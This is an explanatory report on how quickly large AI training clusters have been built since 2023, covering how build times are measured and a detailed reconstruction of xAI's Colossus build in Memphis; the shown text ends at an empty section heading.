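# How fast large AI training clusters have been built since 2023

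## What it means to build a training cluster, and how build time is measured

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. Most of the chips in these clusters are GPUs, processors that do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once, and most of the GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Since 2023 AI companies have built clusters of tens and then hundreds of thousands of GPUs, some of them on sites that can draw as much electricity as a large city. Published build times range from about four months to more than three years, partly because some builders are faster and some projects are much bigger, and partly because people measure build time between different start and end events.

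### The parts of a cluster

Manufacturers mount the chips in computers called servers, which also hold ordinary processors, memory and network cards. They stack the servers in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. One widely used Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts (kW). A rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers.

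The chips have to sit close together because training is a single calculation. In the most common arrangement, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the training data. After every step, which may last a few seconds, the groups exchange their corrections to the model and average them. No group can begin the next step until the exchange is over, so a slow link or a dead GPU can delay all the rest. A warehouse with 100,000 GPUs in powered racks therefore becomes a training cluster only after workers have installed and tested the network between them.

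All that power ends up as heat. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air. The electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from on-site gas turbines, or both, usually with diesel generators as backup.

A training cluster can be spread over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 20 data centers, each with 5,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that most builders were installing in 2023 and 2024), doing the work of one site with 100,000. If the split raised costs by 30 percent, the paper's illustrative figure, a state could easily pay it. Epoch AI guessed in late 2025 that companies would mostly keep to single sites for another two years, partly because links between sites add points of failure, though it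 called this far from clear. Nearly all the build times below are for single sites, and a state that spread its chips over many small ones would face a different construction job.

### Seven milestones, and three honest answers

The table gives the milestones in their usual order, with dates for an imaginary company that buys an empty factory and fills it with 100,000 GPUs.

| Milestone | Meaning | Invented date |
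|---|---|---|
| Site acquisition | The company buys or leases the land or building | 1 February |
| Construction start | Crews begin visible clearing or building work | 1 April |
| First power | Electricity reaches the computer halls | 20 June |
| First rack | Workers roll the first rack of chips into place | 11 July |
| First training | A first training job runs on any part of the cluster | 1 August |
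| Full operation | All chips of the stated phase are installed, powered and usable | 1 February, one year after the purchase |
| First finished model | The company completes a model that it trained there | 1 June |

A cluster's build time depends on which events start and end the count. Suppose a company starts paying for a site in February, the building contractor arrives in April, and the first racks are installed in July. Training starts on 1 August with 10,000 GPUs, and the last of the 100,000 GPUs comes into use the following February. The build time is then three weeks from first rack to first training, four months from the contractor's arrival to first training, or 12 months from the first payment to full use. All three figures are correct, but combining the end date of one count with the cluster size from another is misleading. "100,000 GPUs in four months" would be wrong, because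 only 10,000 were running by then.

Even the 12-month count leaves out earlier work. The company may have ordered its chips and transformers long before it bought the factory, and other people put up the walls and roof years earlier. A retrofit, which puts a cluster in an existing building, saves that construction time compared with a new build on cleared land. Converge Digest quoted Elon Musk as saying of his company xAI's cluster in Memphis in 2024, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days", but the quote doesn't specify what he counted as the start.

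### Chips and megawatts

Builders give the size of a cluster in chips or in megawatts (MW), and neither figure means much without a definition. Since a newer chip may do the work of two or three older ones, analysts count in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets that peak at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that it believes most frontier training runs use:

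H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so the unit compares hardware and does not measure how much training anyone has done.

IT power is the electrical power available to the servers, the network and the storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI works both out from the number of chips when it knows it:

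IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The 1.14 covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole facility's power divided by the power for the computers, and Epoch AI uses its value at full load. It assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information about a site.

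Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the IT power of the Memphis cluster's 100,000 H100s as 139 MW. That is 1,390 watts per chip, about twice Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the H100 alone. The whole facility would need about 195 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

Later chips need less power per H100e. An entry in Epoch AI's database for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses the computing capacity, lists 206 MW of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and 254,674 H100e, or 0.81 kW of IT power per H100e. A builder who announces "200 MW" without saying more could therefore mean about 103,000 H100s (if this is facility power at a PUE of 1.4), 144,000 H100s (if it is IT power) or nearly 250,000 H100e of newer chips (also if it is IT power). These power figures are for capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

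### Kinds of evidence

Only the company and its contractors see the first rack arrive or the first training job start, so for those two milestones a company statement is often all there is. Companies use the word "operational" loosely. Epoch AI found that some apply it from the day when a site draws power and others from the day when the computing cluster is online. Chip counts have a trap of their own: one GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so 50,000 GB200s might be 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. (Usually, in Epoch AI's experience, people mean 50,000 GPUs.)

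Statements about a site's current size also sometimes give its planned size. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reproduced a January 2026 post in which Musk called xAI's second site operational and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". In Epoch AI's data, the site reaches 946 MW of IT power on 15 June. If part of it was running in January, Musk was right to call it operational, but the gigawatt claim was premature.

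Permits are useful mainly because they don't come from the company's press office. American authorities generally require an air quality permit for backup diesel generators and gas turbines, and applicants have to list the machines, often with building plans attached. The total backup capacity is a fair guide to the peak power of many data centers, though at the largest AI sites it can fall far below the peak. Applications describe plans, however, which can change after filing. Permit dates are also a poor guide to when work started, which may be long after approval or before it. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. Utility records can show when a substation was ready to deliver a given number of megawatts, but that date tends to be later than the start of training, since a site with its own turbines may have been training for months by then.

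Securities filings are fairly reliable because listed companies are legally accountable for what they tell investors. They are useful for tracking leases, spending and delays that companies admit, but they seldom describe individual sites, and they report by quarter. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' filings to estimate how many chips are in service. It assumes that sales are spread evenly across each reporting period, because those periods do not always match calendar quarters, and that chips enter use about one quarter after they are sold. This method is too imprecise to date an installation that took three weeks.

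Satellite images let analysts track construction without anyone's cooperation. They show land clearing, roofs and, most usefully, cooling equipment, which has to stand outdoors. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days, clouds permitting, but these are coarse, and sharp commercial images of a given site are sporadic. The roof hides the racks and network, which also makes retrofits hard to date because the roof is there from the start. For the Memphis retrofit, Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 from a new road on the site.

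Analysts can also misread images. Epoch AI's analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which they thought absurd for its size, and later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Judging from an image whether a building is late also requires knowing when it was due. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported in 2026 that satellite readings pointed to delays of more than three months at major American projects, which the companies denied. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, objected to similar claims that half of the data centers due in 2026 were late, arguing that the sources for those claims take announcements at face value. The firm has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is sound because a project can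 miss a date that its builders never seriously planned to meet.

### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI combines these kinds of evidence and publishes dated entries for about a hundred sites, which are the source of much of the independent record of build times. It dates the start of construction from the first land clearing or building work shown in satellite images or local permits. It dates first operation from the first sign of a live electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. Without more direct evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which it considers the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or the power supply is still missing after 150 days, it waits for evidence of both.

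This default is sensible for a general survey, but it makes the data less useful for studying speed. Where Epoch AI has applied it, the interval between roof and first operation is an assumption, so it doesn't show how fast the fitting-out went. If a builder needed only 60 days, the data would show operation starting 90 days later than it did.

For size, Epoch AI prefers to start from the number of chips. Often it does not know the number, and then it counts the cooling units:

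IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, but in the two cases where Epoch AI could learn the actual capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Overall, it thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so for an estimate of 140 MW, the true value would probably be between 100 and 196 MW. Estimates improve with more sources, and for Abilene, Epoch AI had six. They put the facility power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

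Epoch AI has also revised its dates. In April 2026 a post by Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, implied that only 200 MW was running there. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the date for 600 MW was then corrected from 1 April to late May, and the date for the last two buildings from July to November. An error of two months matters little in a two-year project but would make a comparison between four-month projects unreliable. Outsiders also cannot fully check Epoch AI's readings of the satellite images, because it publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyze them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

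### Breakout

A breakout is a state's attempt to train a forbidden AI model after it decides to break an agreement, openly or in secret. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The former nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and a forum post of September 2026, *AI breakout time*, proposes designing a pause in AI development on the same principle, with a target of two to three years. Under a related rule for nuclear inspectors, quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time they need to detect a diversion of material should roughly match the time a state needs to turn it into weapon components, assuming the necessary facilities already exist. For AI, the corresponding facility is a powered, cooled hall with a working network. A state that has chips but no such hall must build one first. Those weeks or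 months lengthen what Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls the response window, the time the other side has to act on a secret advance. The designers of an agreement therefore need to know how quickly a state could assemble a cluster big enough to break the limit they choose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and estimates that 16 H100s perform 10²² in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about a week, using little more than 2 MW of IT power.

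## Build times and expectations from 2023 to mid-2024

Before xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, people commonly estimated that a large data center would take from under a year to about two years to build, plus an uncertain wait for electricity. Most of these estimates were for ordinary data centers, which run websites, banking and video streaming. The largest training clusters at the time had tens of thousands of GPUs, so anyone estimating the build time of a 100,000-GPU cluster had to extrapolate from smaller or different projects.

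### The ordinary sequence

A developer starting from nothing first needs land. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, says a site must have spare grid capacity, nearby internet cables, cooling water, and a low risk of floods, storms and earthquakes. Sites with all of these were already hard to find. The developer also asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. Permits come next, or at the same time.

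After the permits are granted, crews level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell, meaning the walls and roof. During the fit-out that follows, electricians install transformers, which lower the grid voltage to a level the equipment can use, along with batteries and backup generators. Other crews install pumps, pipes and chillers. During commissioning, engineers run the power and cooling systems under an artificial load and deliberately cause failures to see whether the backups start. The racks normally arrive after that. A developer who builds in phases, which Pilz and Heim described as common practice, can run one part of the site while crews build the next.

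By 2024, some equipment took longer to arrive than the building took to build. *How to Build an AI Data Center*, published in June 2024 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes an energy consultant's summary that a data center takes one to two years to build, while getting the energy for it takes "three years to none". A second IFP report, from that autumn, gave waiting times for equipment and power lines. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cited another IFP estimate, for gas power plants.

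| Step or item | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large data center, with best practice | Under a year | Pilz and Heim |
| Data center "build cycle" | 1 to 2 years | Energy consultant, in IFP |
| Finished roof to first operation | About 150 days | Epoch AI's default assumption |
| Delivery of AI chips | About 6 months | IFP |
| Delivery of transformers | 1 to 2 years | IFP |
| Delivery of a 2.5 MW diesel generator | 2 years | IFP |
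| Gas power plant with carbon capture | At least 3 years | IFP, cited by Bye |
| New transmission line | About 10 years | IFP |

The figure for chips is probably too high. IFP's source is an April 2024 Tom's Hardware article whose headline gave the wait for H100s as 8 to 12 weeks, down from up to four months.

Nobody has to add all these times together, because a developer can order transformers on the first day and build the hall while waiting for them. If all the jobs start at once, the longest one sets the date:

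Time until the hall has power = the longest of (hall construction, transformer delivery, grid connection)

If the hall takes 12 months, the transformers 18 and the grid connection 36, the project takes 36 months when all three start together, compared with 66 when they are done one after another. A site that already has its grid connection needs 18 months, and one that also has its transformers needs 12. If the building is also standing, only the fit-out is left, which Epoch AI assumes takes about five months. The same construction crew, working at the same speed, could therefore truthfully report a build time of anywhere from five months to three years. These figures exclude the time to install the transformers after they arrive and to get the network running.

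### Estimates from under a year to nearly four

Pilz and Heim wrote that builders typically complete large projects in under a year if they follow best practice. Their sources were a 2021 publication by the data center company Stack Infrastructure, a consultant's unfinished draft report, and conversations with people in the industry. These are good evidence of what builders thought they could do, but they are not a sample of dated projects. Pilz and Heim did not say when the year begins, but they were probably counting only construction, since they treated the shortages of sites and grid capacity as separate problems.

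Their estimate was also for data centers much smaller than Colossus. They counted any data center above 10 MW as "large" and put a typical new one at about 20 MW, which they calculated was enough for 16,000 H100s. They divided 20 MW by the power of the servers and left out cooling and the network. With Epoch AI's allowances for those, 20 MW is enough for only about 10,000 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 needs roughly ten times the power of a typical new data center of 2023.

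According to Pilz and Heim, projects go faster when builders use prefabricated parts and experienced contractors, order early, get permits quickly, and have power lines and internet cables close by. Installing less backup equipment can also save time and a lot of money. Pilz and Heim put the usual cost of a data center without its computers at $5 million to $15 million per MW, but industry experts told them of cryptocurrency mines, which need little backup or security, built for as little as $500,000 per MW. Pilz and Heim counted AI training among the tasks that need high reliability. This is debatable, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut. A company that trains models for itself could reasonably accept more interruptions than one that rents out servers.

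The consultant's estimate of one to two years is longer than Pilz and Heim's, but the two are compatible if "build cycle" includes design, permits and orders. The consultant also kept energy separate. Including it would have raised the estimate to three years or more for many sites.

Trade publications have printed even longer build times. In Area Development, executives from the property company JLL and its partner Infrapartners, which makes prefabricated data center parts, claimed that prefabrication and parallel work could cut up to 22 months, or about 48 percent, from a typical build for a big cloud company. That implies a typical build takes about 46 months, which must include much more than construction, perhaps everything from the search for a site onward. Both companies also profit from making the usual method look slow.

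Pilz and Heim's estimate has proved more accurate than the longer ones, at least for single buildings. According to ENR's *Digging Deeper*, the contractors at Abilene later showed they could deliver each 474,000-square-foot building in under a year. The idea that a builder must wait for a grid connection proved less accurate. By the autumn of 2024, IFP considered on-site power the most practical way to supply the largest clusters, and noted that xAI had already started up its Memphis site with about 14 portable gas turbines. Long queues for grid connections still mattered to companies that wanted cheap or clean power, but training no longer had to wait for a connection.

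### The clusters of 2023 and early 2024

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on 25,000 GPUs that used about 30 MW, according to IFP. Google trained Gemini Ultra on 55,000 of its own TPU chips across several data centers. By early 2024 Meta had two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, and it used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Bye. These figures show the scale of the clusters but not how fast they were built, because they don't include when each company ordered its chips, whether the building already existed or how long it took to start the first job.

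Counts of construction projects also don't measure how long a single project takes. IFP reported that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, was building 28 data centers in 2024. Finishing all of them within the year would have meant opening one every 13 days on average, but each could have taken two years to build because CoreWeave was working on many at once. Similarly, a company or state with a large construction industry may finish a lot of capacity every month and still be unable to complete one particular cluster quickly.

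Installing GPUs in an existing data center saved the time needed to build a shell, but the halls of that period were poorly suited to their power and heat. IFP wrote that racks in the biggest cloud companies' data centers might reach 20 kW or more, about twice the ordinary figure. Nvidia's standard design put 32 H100s in a rack that could use more than 40 kW. Conventional air cooling probably reached its limit at 20 to 30 kW per rack, or perhaps 50 kW with extra heat exchangers. Nvidia suggested putting fewer servers in each rack or spacing the racks out.

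Either choice takes up more floor space and cable. An H100 server with eight GPUs needs 10.2 kW, so a hall with about 10 kW per rack can hold roughly one server in each. A cluster of 24,576 GPUs would then fill 3,072 racks, compared with 768 at 32 GPUs per rack. The racks would also be farther apart and need longer cables, which is a drawback when all the GPUs have to exchange data after every step. Meta canceled several data center projects to redesign them for AI. A company in that position had partly wasted the months it spent on the old design, and a bare industrial building with plenty of power might have been more useful to it than a half-finished data center.

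Even the leading companies expected to wait for a cluster of 100,000 newer GPUs. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning one in Wisconsin with about 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and IFP gave its launch date as 2026.

### The 18 to 24 months quoted to xAI

xAI was renting its computers at this point. It leased 24,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle to train its Grok 2 model, The Decoder (2024) reported. In an interview covered by Data Center Dynamics, Musk said that Grok 2 needed about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 and later models would need 100,000.

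In Business Today's rather theatrical account of the Grok 3 launch, an xAI engineer recalled that the team could barely get 8,000 GPUs running at a time for Grok 2 because of cooling and power problems. Musk put the number lower, at about 6,500 effective GPUs. If they were talking about the machines leased from Oracle, about two thirds of those GPUs were not contributing to the run at any one time. The account is not a transcript, so the numbers may not be exact.

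For Grok 3, xAI needed four times as many GPUs as it had leased. Musk said at the launch that the estimate for a data center had been 18 to 24 months. According to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, he concluded that if xAI waited that long, "losing is a certainty," and that it would have to do the work itself. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Musk announced that Colossus had come online over the weekend before 2 September 2024, after 122 days by his count. That implies a start around 1 May. A build of 18 to 24 months from that date would have finished between early November 2025 and early May 2026.

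The estimate of 18 to 24 months was therefore badly wrong as a forecast of how soon anyone could have 100,000 GPUs running, even if one adds some months to Musk's count for the work it leaves out. It is less clear that whoever gave him the estimate made a mistake. Musk told the story in February 2025, the date of the launch event in Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), when Colossus had been running for about five months and a long estimate made the achievement look better. xAI's own versions keep only the upper end of the range. *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company was "told it would take 24 months to build", and *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* adds that this was for the world's biggest AI supercomputer. Neither version names the source of the estimate, nor does NewsNation's report.

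The estimate may also have been for constructing a new data center. Eighteen to 24 months was an ordinary time for that in 2024, near the top of the consultant's range and about as long as the slower transformer deliveries. It would be oddly long for equipping a building that already had walls, a roof and an industrial power supply. Musk attributed the difference to the building. He said xAI could not put up a new one in time, so it looked for a vacant factory in good condition and found one in Memphis that the appliance maker Electrolux had left.

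## Colossus in Memphis, 2024: from site to 100,000 GPUs

xAI's claim that it built its first 100,000-GPU cluster in 122 days holds up fairly well as a count of the work in Memphis between the start of May and the start of September 2024. It is a poor measure of the whole project, because xAI had already found a building by then and had probably leased it. The start is also better documented than the finish. Satellite images support the start, whereas the date when all 100,000 GPUs were running seems to come from Musk alone.

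### Who had the factory, and when

Electrolux stopped production in Memphis in June 2022. In December 2023 it sold the factory to an affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee company that renovates old industrial buildings and leases them out. Surrett's *Former Electrolux plant bought by Milwaukee group* (2023) appeared in the local newspaper on 26 December, and the buyer announced the deal the next day in Phoenix Investors' *Building is immediately available for lease* (2023). CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center* gives the 2023 price as $35 million, a figure from a commercial property database rather than the county deed. CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026), citing public records, reported that an affiliate of SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, bought the building from Phoenix in 2026. xAI was therefore a tenant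 throughout the build.

Phoenix does not seem to have bought the factory with xAI in mind, since its announcement called the property "ready for its next manufacturer". *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an article in the newsletter infrastructureresearch, claims that xAI had been building for six months when the public heard of the project in June 2024, which would make the 122-day figure wrong. But the article seems to count from Phoenix's purchase, and it gets two easily checked facts wrong, saying that the factory had stood empty since 2020 and that the buyer issued no press release.

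The date when xAI took control is less certain. Ritter and Kirk (2025) report in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* that xAI had leased the property "by March" and moved in early in June. They give no year for March, but it must be 2024. Phoenix, the landlord, reprinted the article on its website as CoStar News' *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers*, so it apparently did not dispute the date.

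Two other accounts are harder to reconcile with this timeline. Surrett (2024), in *Behind the Musk deal*, described a video call on Sunday, 10 March 2024, in which Ted Townsend, the head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, pitched the city to Musk. Townsend had rehearsed the pitch at least a dozen times, so xAI had probably not yet signed a lease. If this and the earlier account are both right, xAI signed in the last three weeks of March. That would be quick, though Phoenix had closed its purchase within three weeks of signing the agreement. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, wrote that xAI selected the site only in June. Memphis announced the project that month, and Musk probably toured the factory with Townsend then too, a visit that Calkins mentions in *Elon Musk is great news for Memphis*. Work on the site had started by then, so Hetzner may have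 mistaken the announcement for the decision.

The evidence for that work is the new road that Epoch AI dates to 24 April. The image doesn't show who ordered the road, and Phoenix also does building work for its tenants. But a lease was in place by the end of March, so xAI's project is the most likely reason for the road. The road may be a few days older than the image.

The public announcement came six weeks later, on 5 June, when nearly a third of the time between the new road and the finished cluster had passed. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) presented the project as a proposal that still needed approval from the county's development board and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplies the region's electricity. NPR (2024) found that the mayor and the utilities had known in advance, but that several city council members heard of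 it only the night before or on the day. At the press conference, Townsend would not name the location, citing "global security concerns".

### From the first rack to 100,000 GPUs

On 22 July Musk announced that training had started at about 4:20 that morning. In the same post he mentioned 100,000 liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric (remote direct memory access, which lets servers read each other's memory over the network with little delay). The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024) took the post to mean that xAI was already training on 100,000 GPUs.

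The site almost certainly did not have all 100,000 GPUs running when it went live. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024) cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that it had about 32,000 GPUs, with the rest due by the fourth quarter. The grid was supplying only 8 MW, enough for about 4,100 H100s at Epoch AI's figure of 1,390 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.4. Running 32,000 would take about 62 MW, so most of the electricity would have had to come from gas generators on the site. On 2 September, Musk wrote that xAI had brought the "100k H100 training cluster online" that weekend, which also contradicts the idea that all 100,000 were running earlier.

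Data Center Dynamics doubted that training had begun in July, since debugging a new cluster takes time. That doubt was reasonable for a run on the whole cluster, but a first job can use a few thousand GPUs and fail often. Musk's July date became more plausible in October, when NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, said that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor.

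NVIDIA gave no dates for the 19 days. If they ended with the job on 22 July, the first rack arrived on 3 July. They can't have ended on 2 September, because the first rack would then have arrived on 14 August, and Epoch AI has 25,000 H100s running in the building by 11 August. The 19 days therefore measure the time to a first job on part of the cluster. If the first rack arrived on 3 July, getting from there to 100,000 GPUs took 61 days. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps notes on large computers, puts 64 GPUs in each rack. At that density, the full cluster needed about 1,560 racks, so crews would have had to bring an average of about 26 racks into use each day.

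Epoch AI also lists 25,000 H100e with 35 MW of IT power on 11 August, and 100,000 H100e on 2 September. According to Lockwood, xAI divided the cluster among four halls of 25,000 GPUs each, so the August figure may mark the first finished hall. That figure is lower than the SemiAnalysis estimate from July, but the two are compatible if some of the GPUs in the building were not yet running.

The jump to 100,000 is harder to accept, because it means that 75,000 GPUs came into use in 22 days, or about 3,400 a day. Crews could have managed this if they had already installed most of the racks in the other three halls and only had to connect and start them. But Epoch AI very probably took the 2 September date from Musk's post of that day, so its entry adds little independent support.

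xAI's new parent company has since repeated the claim where a false statement could have legal consequences. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, has the first cluster of about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW coming online in 122 days. That makes an outright invention unlikely. It doesn't settle what "online" means. A cautious reader could instead use 28 October, when NVIDIA described Colossus as a working cluster of 100,000 GPUs, as the latest plausible date. NVIDIA had an interest in the project's reputation too, but it made the statement to its investors.

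| Date | Event | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Phoenix buys the factory from Electrolux | Phoenix Investors; Surrett | High: the buyer's own announcement and a local report |
| 10 March 2024 | Memphis pitches the city to Musk | Surrett | High: exact date, from a participant |
| By end of March | xAI leases the factory | Ritter and Kirk | Medium: year inferred, and Hetzner has xAI choosing the site in June |
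| 24 April | Construction start (a new road) | Epoch AI | Fairly high: satellite evidence, though work may have started slightly earlier |
| 5 June | Public announcement | Greater Memphis Chamber | High |
| 3 July | First rack | Calculated from NVIDIA and Musk's July post | Low: assumes that both refer to the same first job |
| 22 July | First training | Musk's post, in Tom's Hardware | Medium for a small job, very low for 100,000 GPUs |
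| 11 August | 25,000 H100e running | Epoch AI | Medium: an estimate |
| 2 September | 100,000 H100s online | Musk's post, in Hetzner; Epoch AI | Medium: probably one source, with "online" undefined |
| 28 October | 100,000 GPUs in use, expansion under way | NVIDIA | Fairly high as a latest date |
| 7 November | TVA's board approves 150 MW of grid power | infrastructureresearch | Fairly low: the newsletter has errors elsewhere |
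| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 GPUs online | Epoch AI | Medium: based on company statements |

### Testing the 122 days

If xAI's 122 days ended on the weekend of 31 August or the following Monday, they began between 1 and 3 May, about a week after the road appeared. Epoch AI's start and end dates give 131 days. The difference is small, and xAI could easily have started counting when the main contractor arrived or when work began inside the building. There is no reliable evidence that serious construction began much earlier.

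Other starting points give very different results for the same cluster.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch to Musk, 10 March | 100,000 GPUs online, 2 September | 176 |
| Latest likely date of the lease, 31 March | Same | 155 |
| Construction start, 24 April | Same | 131 |
| Start implied by xAI's count, 3 May | Same | 122 |
| Public announcement, 5 June | Same | 89 |
| First rack, about 3 July | Same | 61 |
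| Construction start, 24 April | First training, 22 July | 89 |
| Construction start, 24 April | NVIDIA's statement, 28 October | 187 |

According to the headline of Hetzner's article, Colossus was built in "just three months from start to finish", but the article quotes Musk's figure of 122 days, or four months. Three months is about right counting from the public announcement, but work had begun six weeks earlier.

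The 122 days leave out the search for a site. At least 54 days passed between the pitch and early May, and xAI must have spent some time looking at vacant factories before that. They also leave out an unknown part of the work of getting the chips. The wait for H100s that spring was reportedly 8 to 12 weeks, so for racks to arrive on 3 July, someone had to order the chips between about 10 April and 8 May. An order for 100,000 was unusually large, so the real date may have been much earlier. xAI also had a source of chips that few competitors could match. According to Hetzner, it took some already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. xAI raised $6 billion in May, enough to cover the first phase, whose capital cost Epoch AI puts at $5.3 billion. A state that already held its chips wouldn't need to acquire them, so leaving out that work matters less for a breakout than for a company planning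 a new cluster.

The 122 days also leave out the construction of the building, which is a bigger omission. Phoenix was offering a 2013 factory with 785,000 square feet under one roof, heavy electrical feeds, a cooling tower, fire suppression, full air conditioning and 61 loading docks. These were not enough for 100,000 GPUs, but xAI did not have to start from undeveloped land. SpaceX nevertheless compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center on undeveloped land, which makes xAI look six times as fast as everyone else.

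A better comparison is the fit-out of a finished shell, for which Epoch AI's default is 150 days from roof to first operation. If Musk's July date is right, xAI started its first training job 89 days after the first visible work, about 40 percent less than that default. It reached the claimed 100,000 GPUs after 131 days. This is very fast, especially for a cluster of that size in a building designed for making ovens, but the advantage is much smaller than sixfold.

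Permanent power came after the 122-day build. If infrastructureresearch has the date right, xAI declared the cluster online 66 days before TVA's board voted on the 150 MW of grid power. In the meantime, xAI relied heavily on gas turbines.

The 122 days also don't include the work of making a large training run stable, or the run itself. Hetzner reported that Musk told an interviewer in July 2024 he hoped to release Grok 3 by December. xAI presented it in February 2025, almost ten months after the road appeared.

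### The second 100,000

xAI has claimed that it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. This is a separate claim from the 91 days that SpaceX gives for the first part of Colossus 2, a different site. The dated record for the expansion is thinner than for the first phase, and the 92 days fit it only if xAI started or stopped counting at a convenient moment.

Epoch AI's timeline puts 200,000 GPUs online on 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first phase. Of these, 150,000 were H100s and 50,000 were H200s, a version of the same chip with more memory. If the 92 days ended on 17 February, they began on 17 November. But NVIDIA had said on 28 October that xAI was already doubling the cluster, so a doubling that finished on 17 February took at least 112 days. If the 92 days began as soon as the first phase was online, xAI had the additional GPUs by 3 December, two and a half months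 before Epoch AI's date.

That second possibility is open because Epoch AI chose 17 February without a direct observation of the last GPU starting. The date roughly matches what Musk had said, and xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. The expansion may have been complete earlier. It is equally possible that a quarter of the 200,000 GPUs were not yet in regular use, since the report did not show jobs running on all of them. The 168 days are therefore a reasonable figure for the time between the two announcements but a poor estimate of how long the installation took.

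If the second phase took 168 days, it was slower than the first, even though xAI already had the building, the crews and the experience. The most likely reason is that xAI was not working at full speed the whole time. In September 2024 Musk had promised to double the cluster "in a few months", and Hetzner noted that this depended on getting 50,000 H200s. The expansion also needed another 139 MW of IT power, as much as the first phase. Without delivery dates for the chips, nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the time was spent waiting rather than building, so 92 days could be an accurate count of the installation work alone. It would be risky to assume that a builder could double a cluster in 92 days with no preparation already done.

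The eventual size of Colossus is more certain than its dates. According to Epoch AI, xAI had added 30,000 newer GPUs by July 2025, bringing the total to 230,000 GPUs, or about 276,000 H100e. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use the site's entire capacity, which it described as over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. As a paying customer, Anthropic had reason to know the site's capacity, but its figures don't show whether the first 100,000 GPUs were running in September 2024 or some weeks later.

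## How the work at Colossus was done in parallel

xAI finished the first phase of Colossus quickly mainly because it did not wait for the grid. Its permanent 150 MW connection came on 1 May 2025, 241 days after the date that Musk gave for 100,000 running GPUs, and gas turbines on the site filled most of the gap. The turbines would have saved little time without an empty factory ready for the GPUs, and the factory would have saved little without the turbines.

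### What the site already had

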